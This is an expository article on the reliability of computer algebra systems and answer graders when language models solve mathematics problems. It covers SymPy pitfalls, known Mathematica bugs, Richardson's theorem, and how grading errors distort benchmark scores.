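By default, SymPy's solve function excludes any root that makes a denominator zero. SymPy's *Solving Guidance* describes a setting, check=False, that skips this test to save time. With this setting, solve returns the invalid solution 0 as well as π for the equation sin(*x*)/*x* = 0. A model that copies this setting from another program has to remove such roots itself.

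Roots that are mathematically valid but do not answer the question are harder to exclude automatically. One of Davis and Aaronson's problems assumes that IQs follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and asks for which *n* the number of people with IQ *n* most exceeds the number with IQ *n* + 1. The answer is where the curve falls most steeply. Setting the second derivative to zero gives 85 and 115, but the curve rises most steeply at 85, so the answer is near 115. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter failed to exclude the wrong root. A year later, in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave the same problem to an early reasoning model, which answered with the point where the curve rises most steeply.

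### How often the setup went wrong

Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 problems in three sets. The first set had deliberately arbitrary details, the second needed no calculation, and the third had more natural numerical questions. Davis reused all three sets.

| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
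| Calculation-free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Davis and Aaronson use the term "interface failures" for cases where GPT-4 could not put a question into a form that produced a useful result. In one case, it called Wolfram Alpha 40 times to find the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it can give the date without a tool.

Davis and Aaronson's notes on individual answers show that many errors came before the calculation. They used the label "misunderstood problem" when a human with the same answer would not have understood the task, and "wrong analysis" when the mathematical setup was faulty. In the arbitrary numerical set, these two labels cover 16 of the 23 answers that got no credit with Wolfram Alpha, and 11 of the 22 with Code Interpreter. Only one of the 45 is labeled "miscalculated", with a question mark, so better arithmetic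 would have fixed few of these answers. Davis and Aaronson warn that the line between the first two labels is unclear and that the test is too small for statistical conclusions.

The reasoning model did much better but still omitted some conditions of the problems. In a problem about a satellite, it ignored the Earth's rotation although Davis had told it not to. In another, it left out the requirement that one corner of a rotated cube lie in a given plane. It also treated two atomic nuclei as attracting each other, although both are positively charged and therefore repel. Davis's tally may be slightly generous, since it counts eight of the arbitrary numerical problems as wrong, while the commentary describes errors in ten.

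### SymCode

Better instructions might prevent some of these mistakes. In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had models write each solution as a single SymPy script with no surrounding prose. Their prompt covers most of the choices above. The model must identify the variables, constraints and goal in comments, define symbols with suitable assumptions, and explain each step. It must then substitute the solutions into the original equations, remove invalid ones and print only the final answer.

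An extended version, SymCode+, adds a debugging loop. If the script crashes or fails one of its own checks, the system sends the error message back to the model with an instruction to fix the code. The loop ends when a script runs successfully or the model reaches a limit of two or three attempts.

The researchers compared both versions with three ways of reasoning in prose. In chain of thought, the model works step by step. In tree of thoughts, it explores several approaches and drops the weaker ones. In decomposition, it divides the problem into smaller ones. The test problems came from MATH-500 (a set of school competition problems), the harder OlympiadBench, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent.

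| Model and problems | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts | Decomposition | SymCode | SymCode+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (90B), MATH-500 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B), OlympiadBench | 34.4 | 36.8 | 36.0 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B), AIME | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-nano, MATH-500 | 93.4 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5-nano, OlympiadBench | 63.2 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
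| GPT-5-nano, AIME | 51.6 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20B), MATH-500 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| GPT-OSS (20B), OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 24.8 | 23.2 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-OSS (20B), AIME | 11.6 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 18.3 | 21.6 |

The paper's headline gains, measured with GPT-5-nano on OlympiadBench, are 13.6 percentage points over chain of thought for SymCode and 16.8 for SymCode+. The gains over tree of thoughts, the best prose method in that test, are 8.8 and 12 points.

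Writing code did not always help. Llama 3.2 scored lower on OlympiadBench with plain SymCode than with any prose method, and 5.6 points lower than with tree of thoughts. Adding the debugging loop closed the gap. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues attribute the lower score to Llama's weaker coding. Consistent with this, Llama needed the loop on more than 28% of problems, the highest rate of the three models. On MATH-500, GPT-5-nano was most accurate with chain of thought, even when SymCode included the loop.

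The size of the gains is less certain than the table suggests. The paper describes 674 OlympiadBench problems, but all 15 scores on that benchmark are multiples of 0.8, which suggests that only 125 were used. If so, Llama's deficit of 5.6 points is seven problems. The prose results for GPT-OSS on the AIME also look too low. In Lin and Xu's experiment, the smaller Qwen3-8B, without a tool, solved more than half of the problems from the same two years. A limit on answer length, or something else in the setup, may have lowered GPT-OSS's scores.

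The researchers left out PAL and similar methods, so the main results do not separate the effect of SymPy from that of running any code at all. In a smaller test, they removed parts of SymCode+ one after another for GPT-5-nano on the AIME. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without the debugging loop, to 58.5% without the checks as well, and to 48.3% when ordinary numerical Python also replaced SymPy. The last version did slightly worse than tree of thoughts. Exact algebra therefore seems to account for much of the gain on the AIME, though the test has only 60 problems.

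SymCode's scripts were also shorter, averaging 699 tokens, against 1,770 for tree of thoughts and 2,991 for chain of thought. These figures exclude GPT-5-nano's hidden reasoning, so the total reduction in tokens is unknown.

### Visible and invisible errors

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues argue that SymCode replaces opaque reasoning errors with transparent programming errors. They classified GPT-5-nano's AIME failures by hand. With tree of thoughts, 41.4% came from arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% from faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misinterpreting the problem, 31.3% from using the library incorrectly, and the remaining 12.5% mostly from endless loops or failed checks.

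Arithmetic mistakes disappear as a category, as one would expect with exact computation. However, the SymCode percentages correspond to nine, five and two cases, 16 in total, while an accuracy of 61.7% on 60 problems leaves 23 wrong answers. The paper does not explain the difference, and the seven missing cases could change the proportions considerably.

The claim about transparency fits some of these categories better than others. The paper's example of a SymCode failure is a script that tries to add up a list of solution pairs as if they were numbers. Python stops with an error message, which the debugging loop can use. A misinterpretation, the most common failure, may produce no error message. For example, an equation with *n* + 2 in place of *n* + 1 is valid code, so the loop never starts if the script runs and its checks pass.

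The checks often can't catch a misreading of the problem, because the model derives them from the same reading. One of the paper's successful scripts shows this. The task is to find the length *QT*, given a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = 4, *BC* = 6 and *AC* = 8, and squares *ABQR* and *BCST* drawn on the outside of the triangle. The script puts *A* at (0, 0) and *B* at (4, 0), solves two distance equations for *C*, constructs both squares and correctly prints 2√10. It then checks the distances from *C* to *A* and *B* with the same equations it used to find *C*, so the check doesn't test the squares.

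Suppose the model had drawn the square on *BC* toward the inside of the triangle. This would change only two signs in the line of code that defines *T*. The script would then print 8, a whole number that looks more like a competition answer than 2√10 does, and both checks would still pass. To catch this error, a check would have to use the word "external", for example by testing whether *T* and *A* lie on opposite sides of the line through *B* and *C*, but a model that had overlooked the word would have no reason to write that test.

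Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues acknowledge that a script can pass weak checks and still be wrong. But code makes a wrong setup easier for a person to find. The line that defines *T* is short, and a reader who knows the problem can compare it with the word "external" without working through pages of prose. This helps only if someone reads the code, and a script that prints a plausible answer gives people little reason to read it.

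## Errors and limits of the algebra system itself

Even when a model's code matches the problem, a bug in the CAS that runs it can produce a wrong answer. Running the code again won't normally reveal the error, because a CAS is deterministic and gives the same output for the same input. A CAS can also fail without a bug, because some mathematical problems have no general method of solution.

A computer algebra system can fail in four ways. It may return the input unevaluated, run until a time limit stops it, return a result that holds only under unstated conditions (for example, that some symbol is not zero), or return a false result. A user can see that an integral came back unevaluated or that a run timed out, but conditional and false results look the same as correct ones.

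### When no answer comes back

An unevaluated integral or equation may have no solution in standard functions, or the system may lack a method for it. *Computer Algebra Independent Differential Equations Tests* (2025) reports that in October 2025, Maple 2025.1 solved 96.1% of 25,416 differential equations from textbooks, Mathematica 14.3 solved 94.9% and SymPy 1.14 solved 70.6%. SymPy left about 7,500 equations unsolved, most of which another system could solve. A failure in SymPy, the system that models most often have available, is therefore weak evidence that a problem has no solution.

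A timeout can have causes unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes a bug in SageMath 5.6, which never finished computing the determinants of some large integer matrices. Demeyer found that it stalled only for sizes from 51 × 51 to 63 × 63. For these sizes, the program tried to find the determinant from its remainders after division by certain large primes. After a recent change elsewhere in the code, SageMath computed those remainders by calling the original determinant function again, which created an infinite loop. Choosing a different determinant algorithm avoided the problem, and a user can try the same after an unexplained timeout.

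A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of joint research by people and machines, describes programs that look for a formula of a chosen general form and check it against known data. If they find none, the form may be too narrow or the whole approach may be wrong. The researchers made their programs report how many candidates existed before the data check. Zero candidates meant the form was too narrow, while candidates that all failed the check pointed to a wrong approach. Before adding this count, the researchers had wasted considerable effort widening a search that could never have contained the answer.

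Algebra systems sometimes fail on a problem that they can solve once it is rewritten. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), a benchmark of integrals, limits and similar problems, gives an integral that SymPy, Mathematica and WolframAlpha all failed to solve. GPT-4o, working without software, considered a correct substitution but got the wrong answer. The researchers then told it to simplify the integral by substitution first and to write code for the simpler version, which Mathematica solved. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, this example does not show how often a model would find it unprompted.

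### Richardson's theorem

A program can check whether two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and trying to simplify the difference to zero. In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression in a variable *x* is zero for every value of *x*. The theorem applies to expressions built from *x*, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and nesting, using the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Any program that tests such expressions must give a wrong answer, give up or run forever on at least one of them.

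This is because these expressions can encode questions about whole numbers, since sin(π*x*) is zero exactly when *x* is a whole number. For any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, mathematicians can construct a function *f*(*x*) that is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution (Richardson's original proof used an earlier, related result). The absolute value turns the question of whether *f* is ever negative into a test for zero, because |*f*(*x*)| − *f*(*x*) is zero for every *x* exactly when *f* is never negative.

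The theorem still allows reliable tests for narrower classes of expressions. For example, a program can always decide whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding both. But in general, *a* and *b* may be equal even if `simplify(a - b)` returns something other than 0.

Numerical evaluation can prove that two expressions differ, but it can't prove that they are equal. *FunGrim* (2020), which presents a library of formulas for special functions, describes a comparison that computes an interval guaranteed to contain each number. If the intervals don't overlap, the numbers differ. For example, *e*^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than 10⁻¹². Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't distinguish them, but a calculation with 40 digits can. If the numbers are equal, the intervals overlap at any precision, so only algebra can prove that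 they are equal.

Many failures to recognise zero have nothing to do with Richardson's theorem. Shalyt and colleagues made some of their problems harder by inserting expressions equal to 1, and SymPy could not simplify two of these:

sinh(log(*Qx* + √(*Q*²*x*² + 1))) / (*Qx*)

(tan *v* + tan *w*) / ((1 − tan *v* · tan *w*) · tan(*Qx*)), where *v* = *x* and *w* = (*Q* − 1)*x*

Both have short proofs. In the first expression, let *y* = *Qx* and *u* = *y* + √(*y*² + 1). Then 1/*u* = √(*y*² + 1) − *y*, so sinh(log *u*) = (*u* − 1/*u*)/2 = *y*, and dividing by *y* gives 1. The second follows from the addition formula for tangents, because *v* + *w* = *Qx*. SymPy's simplify function did not find these steps, although the language models in the study simplified both expressions correctly when given them on their own.

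Mathematicians have the same difficulty with commercial systems. *Uniformization of embedded surfaces* (2016), which relies heavily on Maple, mentions a few expressions that had to be zero for indirect reasons but Maple did not simplify to zero.

### Division by zero

Conditions are also easy to omit. Shalyt and colleagues describe the two ASyMOB expressions as equal to 1 for any *Q* and *x*, but at *x* = 0 both become 0/0, which is undefined.

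A computer algebra system often leaves out the conditions under which its answer holds. When solving *ax* = *b* for *x*, SymPy returns *b*/*a*. This is wrong if *a* is zero, because the equation then has no solution unless *b* is also zero, in which case every *x* is a solution. A language model that carries *b*/*a* through several more steps may never return to this case. Some functions do include the exception. SymPy's integral of *x*ⁿ has a separate case for *n* = −1, where the answer is log *x*, while Mathematica returns only *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1), which is undefined when *n* = −1.

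According to *FunGrim*, bugs often arise because some systems use a variable both as a formal symbol and as an unknown number. Simplifying *x*/*x* to 1 is correct for a formal symbol, which is never zero, but an unknown number might be zero.

### Logarithms and roots

Every complex number except zero has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2π*i*. Software has to choose one of them, and this choice is called a branch. With the usual choice, log(−1) is π*i*. The rule log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b* then fails for *a* = *b* = −1, because the left side is log 1 = 0 and the right side is 2π*i*. The rule holds for positive numbers, so a CAS may not apply it until the code declares the symbols positive.

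The value of a root also depends on a convention. The number −8 has three cube roots, −2 and 1 ± √3*i*. A school textbook gives −2, but SymPy and Mathematica treat (−8)^(1/3) as 1 + √3*i*. If a model writes −2 in prose and its code prints a complex number, the two answers use different definitions of the cube root, and neither is an arithmetic error.

Branches can also spoil an integral. One formula whose derivative is 1/(2 + cos *x*) is

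(2/√3) · arctan(tan(*x*/2)/√3).

To integrate from 0 to 2π, a program might subtract the value of this formula at 0 from its value at 2π. Both values are 0, so the result is 0, which can't be right because 1/(2 + cos *x*) is never less than 1/3. The formula drops by 2π/√3 at *x* = π, where the tangent jumps from large positive to large negative values. The correct integral is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. A program that looks for such jumps avoids the error, but they are hard to find in more complicated functions.

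### False results in Mathematica

The best-known study of false results is *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014). Durán, Pérez and Varona came across the errors by accident while computing determinants of integer matrices to look for counterexamples to their own conjectures. One of them found apparent counterexamples with Mathematica, but another, using Maple, found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to a theorem that Karlin and Szegő had proved in 1961, and it gave different results for the same input.

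*Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, a 2013 preprint, describes an error in how Mathematica computed determinants. To isolate it, the three mathematicians generated random 14 × 14 matrices of whole numbers from −99 to 99, multiplied the columns by powers of 10 from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹², and added small random whole numbers. They then computed each determinant twice. For one matrix, Mathematica returned about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the first time and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the second. Maple and Sage both gave the correct value, about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶². Both of Mathematica's results had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. Rounding could not explain the error because the calculation involved only whole numbers.

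The fault affected Mathematica 8 and 9, and a related one remained in version 10. Lichtblau (2014), a Wolfram developer, explained in a discussion of the article on Wolfram's user forum that a typing mistake in the code had hidden a deeper bug. Wolfram fixed the typing mistake in version 10.0.0 and the deeper bug in 10.0.2. Versions 6 and 7 had used a slower method without this problem, so an upgrade had made a basic operation less reliable.

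Durán and colleagues also list three integrals with false results.

| Integral | Result in Mathematica | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| √((2*t*)² + (4 − 3*t*²)²), *t* from 0 to 2 | about 0.88 + 1.17*i* | The function is real and always above 2.2, so the integral is real and above 4.4 |
| *e*^(−*pt*) sinh³ *t*, *t* from 0 to infinity | 6/(9 − 10*p*² + *p*⁴) for *p* between 0 and 1 | For real *p*, the integral is finite only if *p* is greater than 3 |
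| \|*e*^(2π*ix*) + *e*^(2π*iy*)\|, *x* and *y* from 0 to 1 | 0 | The function is positive almost everywhere, and the integral is 4/π |

The first integral is wrong for the same reason as the 1/(2 + cos *x*) example. Lichtblau says that Mathematica failed to detect a singularity in its formula and subtracted the values at the two ends. Wolfram changed the development version to return this integral unevaluated, but that version also stopped solving the integral of the same function from 0 to 1, which Mathematica had previously solved correctly. Developers sometimes have to choose between occasional wrong answers and leaving more problems unsolved.

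A simple bug made the condition for the second integral wrong, though the formula was right. Lichtblau got the correct value for the third integral by adding the assumption that *y* lies between 0 and 1. Maple also returned 0 for this integral, so two separately developed systems gave the same wrong result.

### A limit with added symbols

Shalyt and colleagues report a more recent example from WolframAlpha. The original problem is the limit of (2 tan(*x*/2)/*x*)^(3/*x*²) as *x* approaches 0, which is *e*^(1/4). They added three positive symbols to make it

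*A* · (tan(*Bx*/2)/(*Bx*/2))^(3*C*/(*Bx*)²),

with *x* approaching 0 from above. For small *u*, the logarithm of (tan *u*)/*u* is close to *u*²/3. With *u* = *Bx*/2, this is *B*²*x*²/12, and multiplying by the exponent gives *C*/4. The limit is therefore *Ae*^(*C*/4), but WolframAlpha returned a false value. The added symbols hardly change the method, yet Shalyt and colleagues found several problems that a CAS could solve only without such symbols. In their comparison, added symbols seemed to hurt the algebra systems more than added numbers did, while the models found symbols easier than numbers.

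The false limit appeared in version 14.2.1 of the Wolfram Language, which WolframAlpha uses, and the paper cites Mathematica 14.2 for the commercial system. The paper doesn't give the version of SymPy that failed to simplify the two expressions, and it reports no later retest. Mathematica had reached version 14.3 by October 2025, so these faults may no longer exist. Anyone who depends on one of these operations can check by rerunning the example on their installed version.

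### How people find bugs in these systems

One way to find errors in a computer algebra system is to compare it with a trusted collection of formulas. Cohl, Greiner-Petter and Schubotz (2018), in *Automated Symbolic and Numerical Testing of DLMF Formulae using Computer Algebra Systems*, translated formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Maple and tested 4,078 formulas both symbolically and numerically. Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions and Computer Algebra Systems*, extended this to Mathematica and to 9,977 formulas.

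A test can fail even if the software has no bug. The earlier work confirmed only about 16% of formulas symbolically and 12% numerically, but the other tests could have failed because of a bad translation, a missing condition or the limits of simplification. The library's machine-readable notes leave out the choice of branch, so the software and the formula may use different branches. In one case, the error was a wrong sign in the reference work.

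Another method is fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of test inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith, the program that generated the tests. Frama-C is not a CAS, but its bugs show that even tools built to check other software can contain errors.

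People now use AI agents to look for bugs in algebra systems. Ryu (2026, *AI-assisted SymPy audit*) reports that a group at UCLA used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to examine parts of SymPy and found many relatively simple errors, which people then verified. One SymPy developer replied that many were probably already known. Another said that SymPy had 4,690 open issues, though that count includes requests and other issues that don't involve wrong results. Finding bugs faster doesn't speed up the fixes, because the developers already receive more AI-written changes than they can review.

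New versions can also introduce errors. *Intent and transparency about my research on automated regression testing* (Fu, 2026) describes two cases in which newer SymPy code broke something that had worked. Developers can guard against this with permanent tests. For example, after Demeyer fixed the SageMath loop, SageMath began to check on random matrices that det(*A*²) equals det(*A*)². This test doesn't require knowing the correct determinant in advance.

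These studies count bugs, failed tests or unsolved problems, and the testers often choose difficult inputs. None of them measures how often a CAS gives a false result in ordinary use. A count of 4,690 open issues, for example, can't be converted into the probability that a particular answer is wrong.

### What to do when the software and the model disagree

A disagreement between two answers doesn't show which is wrong, and they may not answer the same question. The user should first compare the exact input with the problem, including the domain, the assumptions and the choice of branch. The same applies when comparing two algebra systems. Rubi's *Integration Test Problems*, a collection for testing integration software, warns that Maxima treats variables as real by default, while the collection's answers are also meant for complex variables.

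If the inputs match, the next step is to put numbers into both answers. The values should satisfy the conditions of the problem but otherwise vary as much as possible, including negative numbers if the problem allows them. If the answers agree to many digits, they are probably the same expression in two forms, and simplify may have failed to show it. If they clearly differ, at least one is wrong, and evaluating the original problem numerically often shows which. In the limit above, *A* = 2, *B* = 3 and *C* = 4 give the answer 2*e*, or about 5.4366. At *x* = 0.01, the original expression is about 5.4368, which supports it. For an integral, a rough lower bound may be enough, as it was for the integral that Mathematica reported as a complex number.

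When a model and a mature computer algebra system disagree about exact arithmetic or polynomial algebra, it makes sense to suspect the model first, because models make mistakes in long calculations much more often. The software is less reliable with integrals, limits and expressions that contain several symbols, and a short derivation from the model may be right, so it is better to read the derivation than to assume the software is correct.

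If the conflict remains, a second calculation should use different software or at least a different algorithm. Durán and colleagues recommend using at least two algebra systems for results that are hard to verify without a computer. In the forum discussion, one user got the correct determinant from Mathematica by taking the reciprocal of the inverse matrix's determinant. Different products are not always independent, however, since WolframAlpha and Mathematica share a language and SageMath uses SymPy for some tasks. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests that agreement is more convincing if the systems were developed separately or work in fundamentally different ways. Even so, Maple and Mathematica both returned 0 for the third integral.

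Testing the suspect function on a problem with a known answer also helps. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems* describes running such a test, and requiring exact agreement, before using any new tool on an open problem. The test showed that one library's routine for simplifying sums and integrals failed on the examples in its own documentation. Without the test, the failure would have been blamed on the mathematics. Passing shows only that the function handles that case, so the known problem should resemble the disputed one, with symbols in the same places and the same kinds of functions.

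## Grading symbolic answers

Final-answer accuracy depends on how a grader compares each answer with the reference answer. The comparison is easy for whole numbers but harder for expressions, because the same expression can be written in many forms.

Shalyt and colleagues give an example from ASyMOB, their benchmark of symbolic problems, in which the reference answer is ½√*x* but Mathematica returns exp((log *x* − 2 log 2)/2). The two are equal, since exp((log *x*)/2) is √*x* and exp(−log 2) is ½.

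A character-by-character comparison would reject Mathematica's answer, as well as √*x* · ½ and *y* = ½√*x*. Rules that delete spaces or strip off "*y* =" handle small variations, but no list of text rules could cover every way to write the same expression. A reliable grader has to use mathematics to decide whether two differently written expressions are equal, a task called equivalence checking.

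### From a written solution to a verdict

ASyMOB's grader first finds the final answer in the model's response with a regular expression, a search pattern for text of a certain form, and then removes formatting commands such as the one that draws a box around the answer. A long solution can contain several candidates, so a pattern may match an intermediate result. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH problems by up to 10 percentage points.

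The grader then converts the answer from LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting formulas, into a SymPy expression. LaTeX describes how a formula looks, which can leave its meaning ambiguous. For example, *a*(*x* + 1) could be a product or a function *a* applied to *x* + 1. SymPy's converter fails on about 9% of the answers, and the grader uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to convert those.

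Gemini receives only the extracted expression and does not check whether it is correct. Translating a finished answer is much easier than finding it, as Shalyt and colleagues argue, but the translator could still drop a bracket from a correct answer or correct a faulty one. The later steps would then grade an expression that the tested model did not write.

Once both answers are SymPy expressions, the grader subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If the result is zero, the answer is correct. For an indefinite integral, the grader also accepts a nonzero constant. For example, (sin² *x*)/2 and −(cos 2*x*)/4 are both correct integrals of sin *x* cos *x*, and they differ by ¼.

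SymPy sometimes fails to simplify the difference between two equivalent answers to zero, and by Richardson's theorem no program could always succeed. ASyMOB's grader therefore also compares the answers numerically. It replaces every variable with a random number, evaluates both expressions and checks that they differ by less than 0.002%. It does this five times, so a wrong answer is unlikely to pass by coincidence. For an indefinite integral, the difference only has to be the same all five times.

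This check can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. A tolerance of 0.002% is one part in 50,000, so the check would accept 60,001 in place of 60,000. That matters for ASyMOB because some of its problems contain coefficients of up to ten digits. The check can also reject a correct integral. Both log *x* and log(*Ax*) are integrals of 1/*x*, and they differ by log *A*. This difference doesn't depend on *x*, but the grader picks a new value of *A* each time, so the five differences would not match.

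ASyMOB's grading procedure ends with the automatic checks. Shalyt and colleagues chose not to have a language model grade answers because it might be biased. Other researchers send answers that fail the automatic checks to a language model or a person.

Even a perfect equivalence check would not be enough for every problem. If the task is to factor *x*⁴ − 3*x*² + 1, a model could return the same polynomial unfactored, and its difference from the reference answer would be zero. If the task is to evaluate an integral, a model could copy the integral from the question, and it would have the right numerical value. For such tasks, the grader also needs a rule about the form of the answer.

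### How grading errors change a score

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct answer marked wrong, and a false positive is a wrong answer marked correct. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *f* the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and *g* the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*g*.

Suppose a model answers 75% of problems correctly, and the grader has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The grader accepts 90% of the correct answers, which contributes 67.5 points to the score, and 2% of the wrong ones, which adds 0.5. The measured score is therefore 68%, seven points below the model's true accuracy.

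With the same grader, a perfect model would score 90%, and a model with a true accuracy of 5% would score 6.4%. The two kinds of error cancel when *a* = *g*/(*f* + *g*), here about 17%. False positives therefore matter most on very hard problems, where most answers are wrong, and false negatives matter most on problems that models usually solve.

Grading errors also affect comparisons between models. If two models have the same error rates, the measured gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.8. But the rates may differ, because models write their answers in different forms. Suppose a second model is right only 72% of the time but writes its answers in a more standard form, so the grader wrongly rejects just 5% of the correct ones. It would score 69% and appear better than the first model.

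If people regrade a sample of the answers, they can estimate *f* and *g* and correct the score with

*a* = (measured accuracy − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*).

For the example, this gives (0.68 − 0.02)/0.88, or 75%. The correction only works if the sample resembles the rest of the answers.

### The SageMath study

In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) gave 133 research-level problems to 15 AI systems, once with SageMath and once without, which produced 3,990 answers. The systems had to write their answers in a form that SymPy can read. The grader, like ASyMOB's, first tried to simplify the difference between each answer and the reference answer to zero.

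This symbolic check accepted 39.2% of the answers. Three model judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, decided the rest by majority vote. They accepted another 747 answers, nearly all of them equivalent to the reference but written differently. This raised the solve rate by 18.7 points to 57.9%. If the final verdicts are right, the symbolic check wrongly rejected about 32% of the correct answers.

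The restored answers made up between 23% and 44% of the correct ones, apparently depending on the system. If two systems each solved 60% of the problems but had false-negative rates at these two extremes, they would score 46% and 34%. Snopov and Magai warn that small gaps between models are fragile.

They suggest that a better symbolic checker could make the judges unnecessary. A numerical comparison like ASyMOB's would be an obvious addition, but it has to test values that the problem allows. One of their problems concerns a family of knots, and the answer is (*p* − 2)/2 rounded down, for whole numbers *p* ≥ 4. The formula (2*p* − 5 + (−1)^*p*)/4 gives the same values for every whole number *p*, but it gives a complex number at *p* = 5.3, so a grader that tried random decimals would reject a correct answer.

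All three judges agreed in 97.2% of cases, but they may sometimes have agreed on the wrong grade, because models can share the same blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The three judges were also among the 15 systems tested, so each graded some of its own answers, though none could restore an answer without another judge's vote.

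Snopov and Magai also inspected 30% of the judged cases by hand and used the human verdict for those. Even if the judges had accepted 5% of the wrong answers, this would explain only about 2 points of the 18.7-point gap. Most of the gap must therefore come from correct answers that SymPy failed to recognize.

### Rule-based graders

Most automatic graders of mathematics apply fixed rules, which may include text comparison, numerical comparison and computer algebra. A widely used one is Math-Verify, from Hugging Face. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested it and two similar programs on answers to problems from four collections. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000.

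More than 99% of the answers that these graders accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest collection. They missed equivalences that depend on context, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes, or 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem.

The 99% figure is a share of the accepted answers, so it doesn't imply that the false-positive rate *g*, which is a share of the wrong answers, is 1%. If three quarters of all answers are correct, *g* could be as high as about 2.6%.

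Huang and colleagues also found that the graders missed more correct answers from stronger models. They think this is because stronger models solve more complex problems, whose answers are harder to compare. If so, measured scores can rise more slowly than the models' actual accuracy.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests graders on rewritten reference answers instead of models' answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, so any rejection is certain to be an error. Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle.

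| Grader | Equivalent answers accepted | Most common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The last two rows show the same program with different settings, which graded about half of the answers differently. With the default setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. For example, an answer could pass on its own but fail when a period followed it. These faults should be much easier to fix than a failure to recognize equal expressions.

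The table does not show that text rules are the best way to grade mathematics, because about half of the rewritten answers tested only spaces and punctuation, which such rules handle well. When Xin rewrote square roots, the text rules rejected 35.1% of the answers, while Math-Verify's default setting rejected only 0.2%. Models don't produce these variations in the same proportions, so the percentages can't be used as *f* for a real benchmark.

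The grader that combines text, numbers and SymPy never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed on 12.7% of them, and a benchmark would normally count those as wrong. It also accepted some wrong answers. Its numerical step tolerates a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference answer was smaller. This makes no difference on the AIME, where answers have at most three digits, but it could on a counting problem with a large answer.

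Gupta and Joshi report similar results from other studies. The developers of the grader TinyV examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. The share of all correct answers that a grader rejects is a different measure and can be much smaller.

### Model judges

A model judge can recognize that "one hundred" means 100, or that an answer in minutes matches one in hours, without a special rule for each case, but it tends to accept more wrong answers than a rule-based grader. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a rule-based grader had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

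The accuracy formula shows why a judge like this can be misleading. The table gives the score each grader would report at three levels of true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Rule-based grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.2% | 71.3% |
| 65% | 58.2% | 66.2% |
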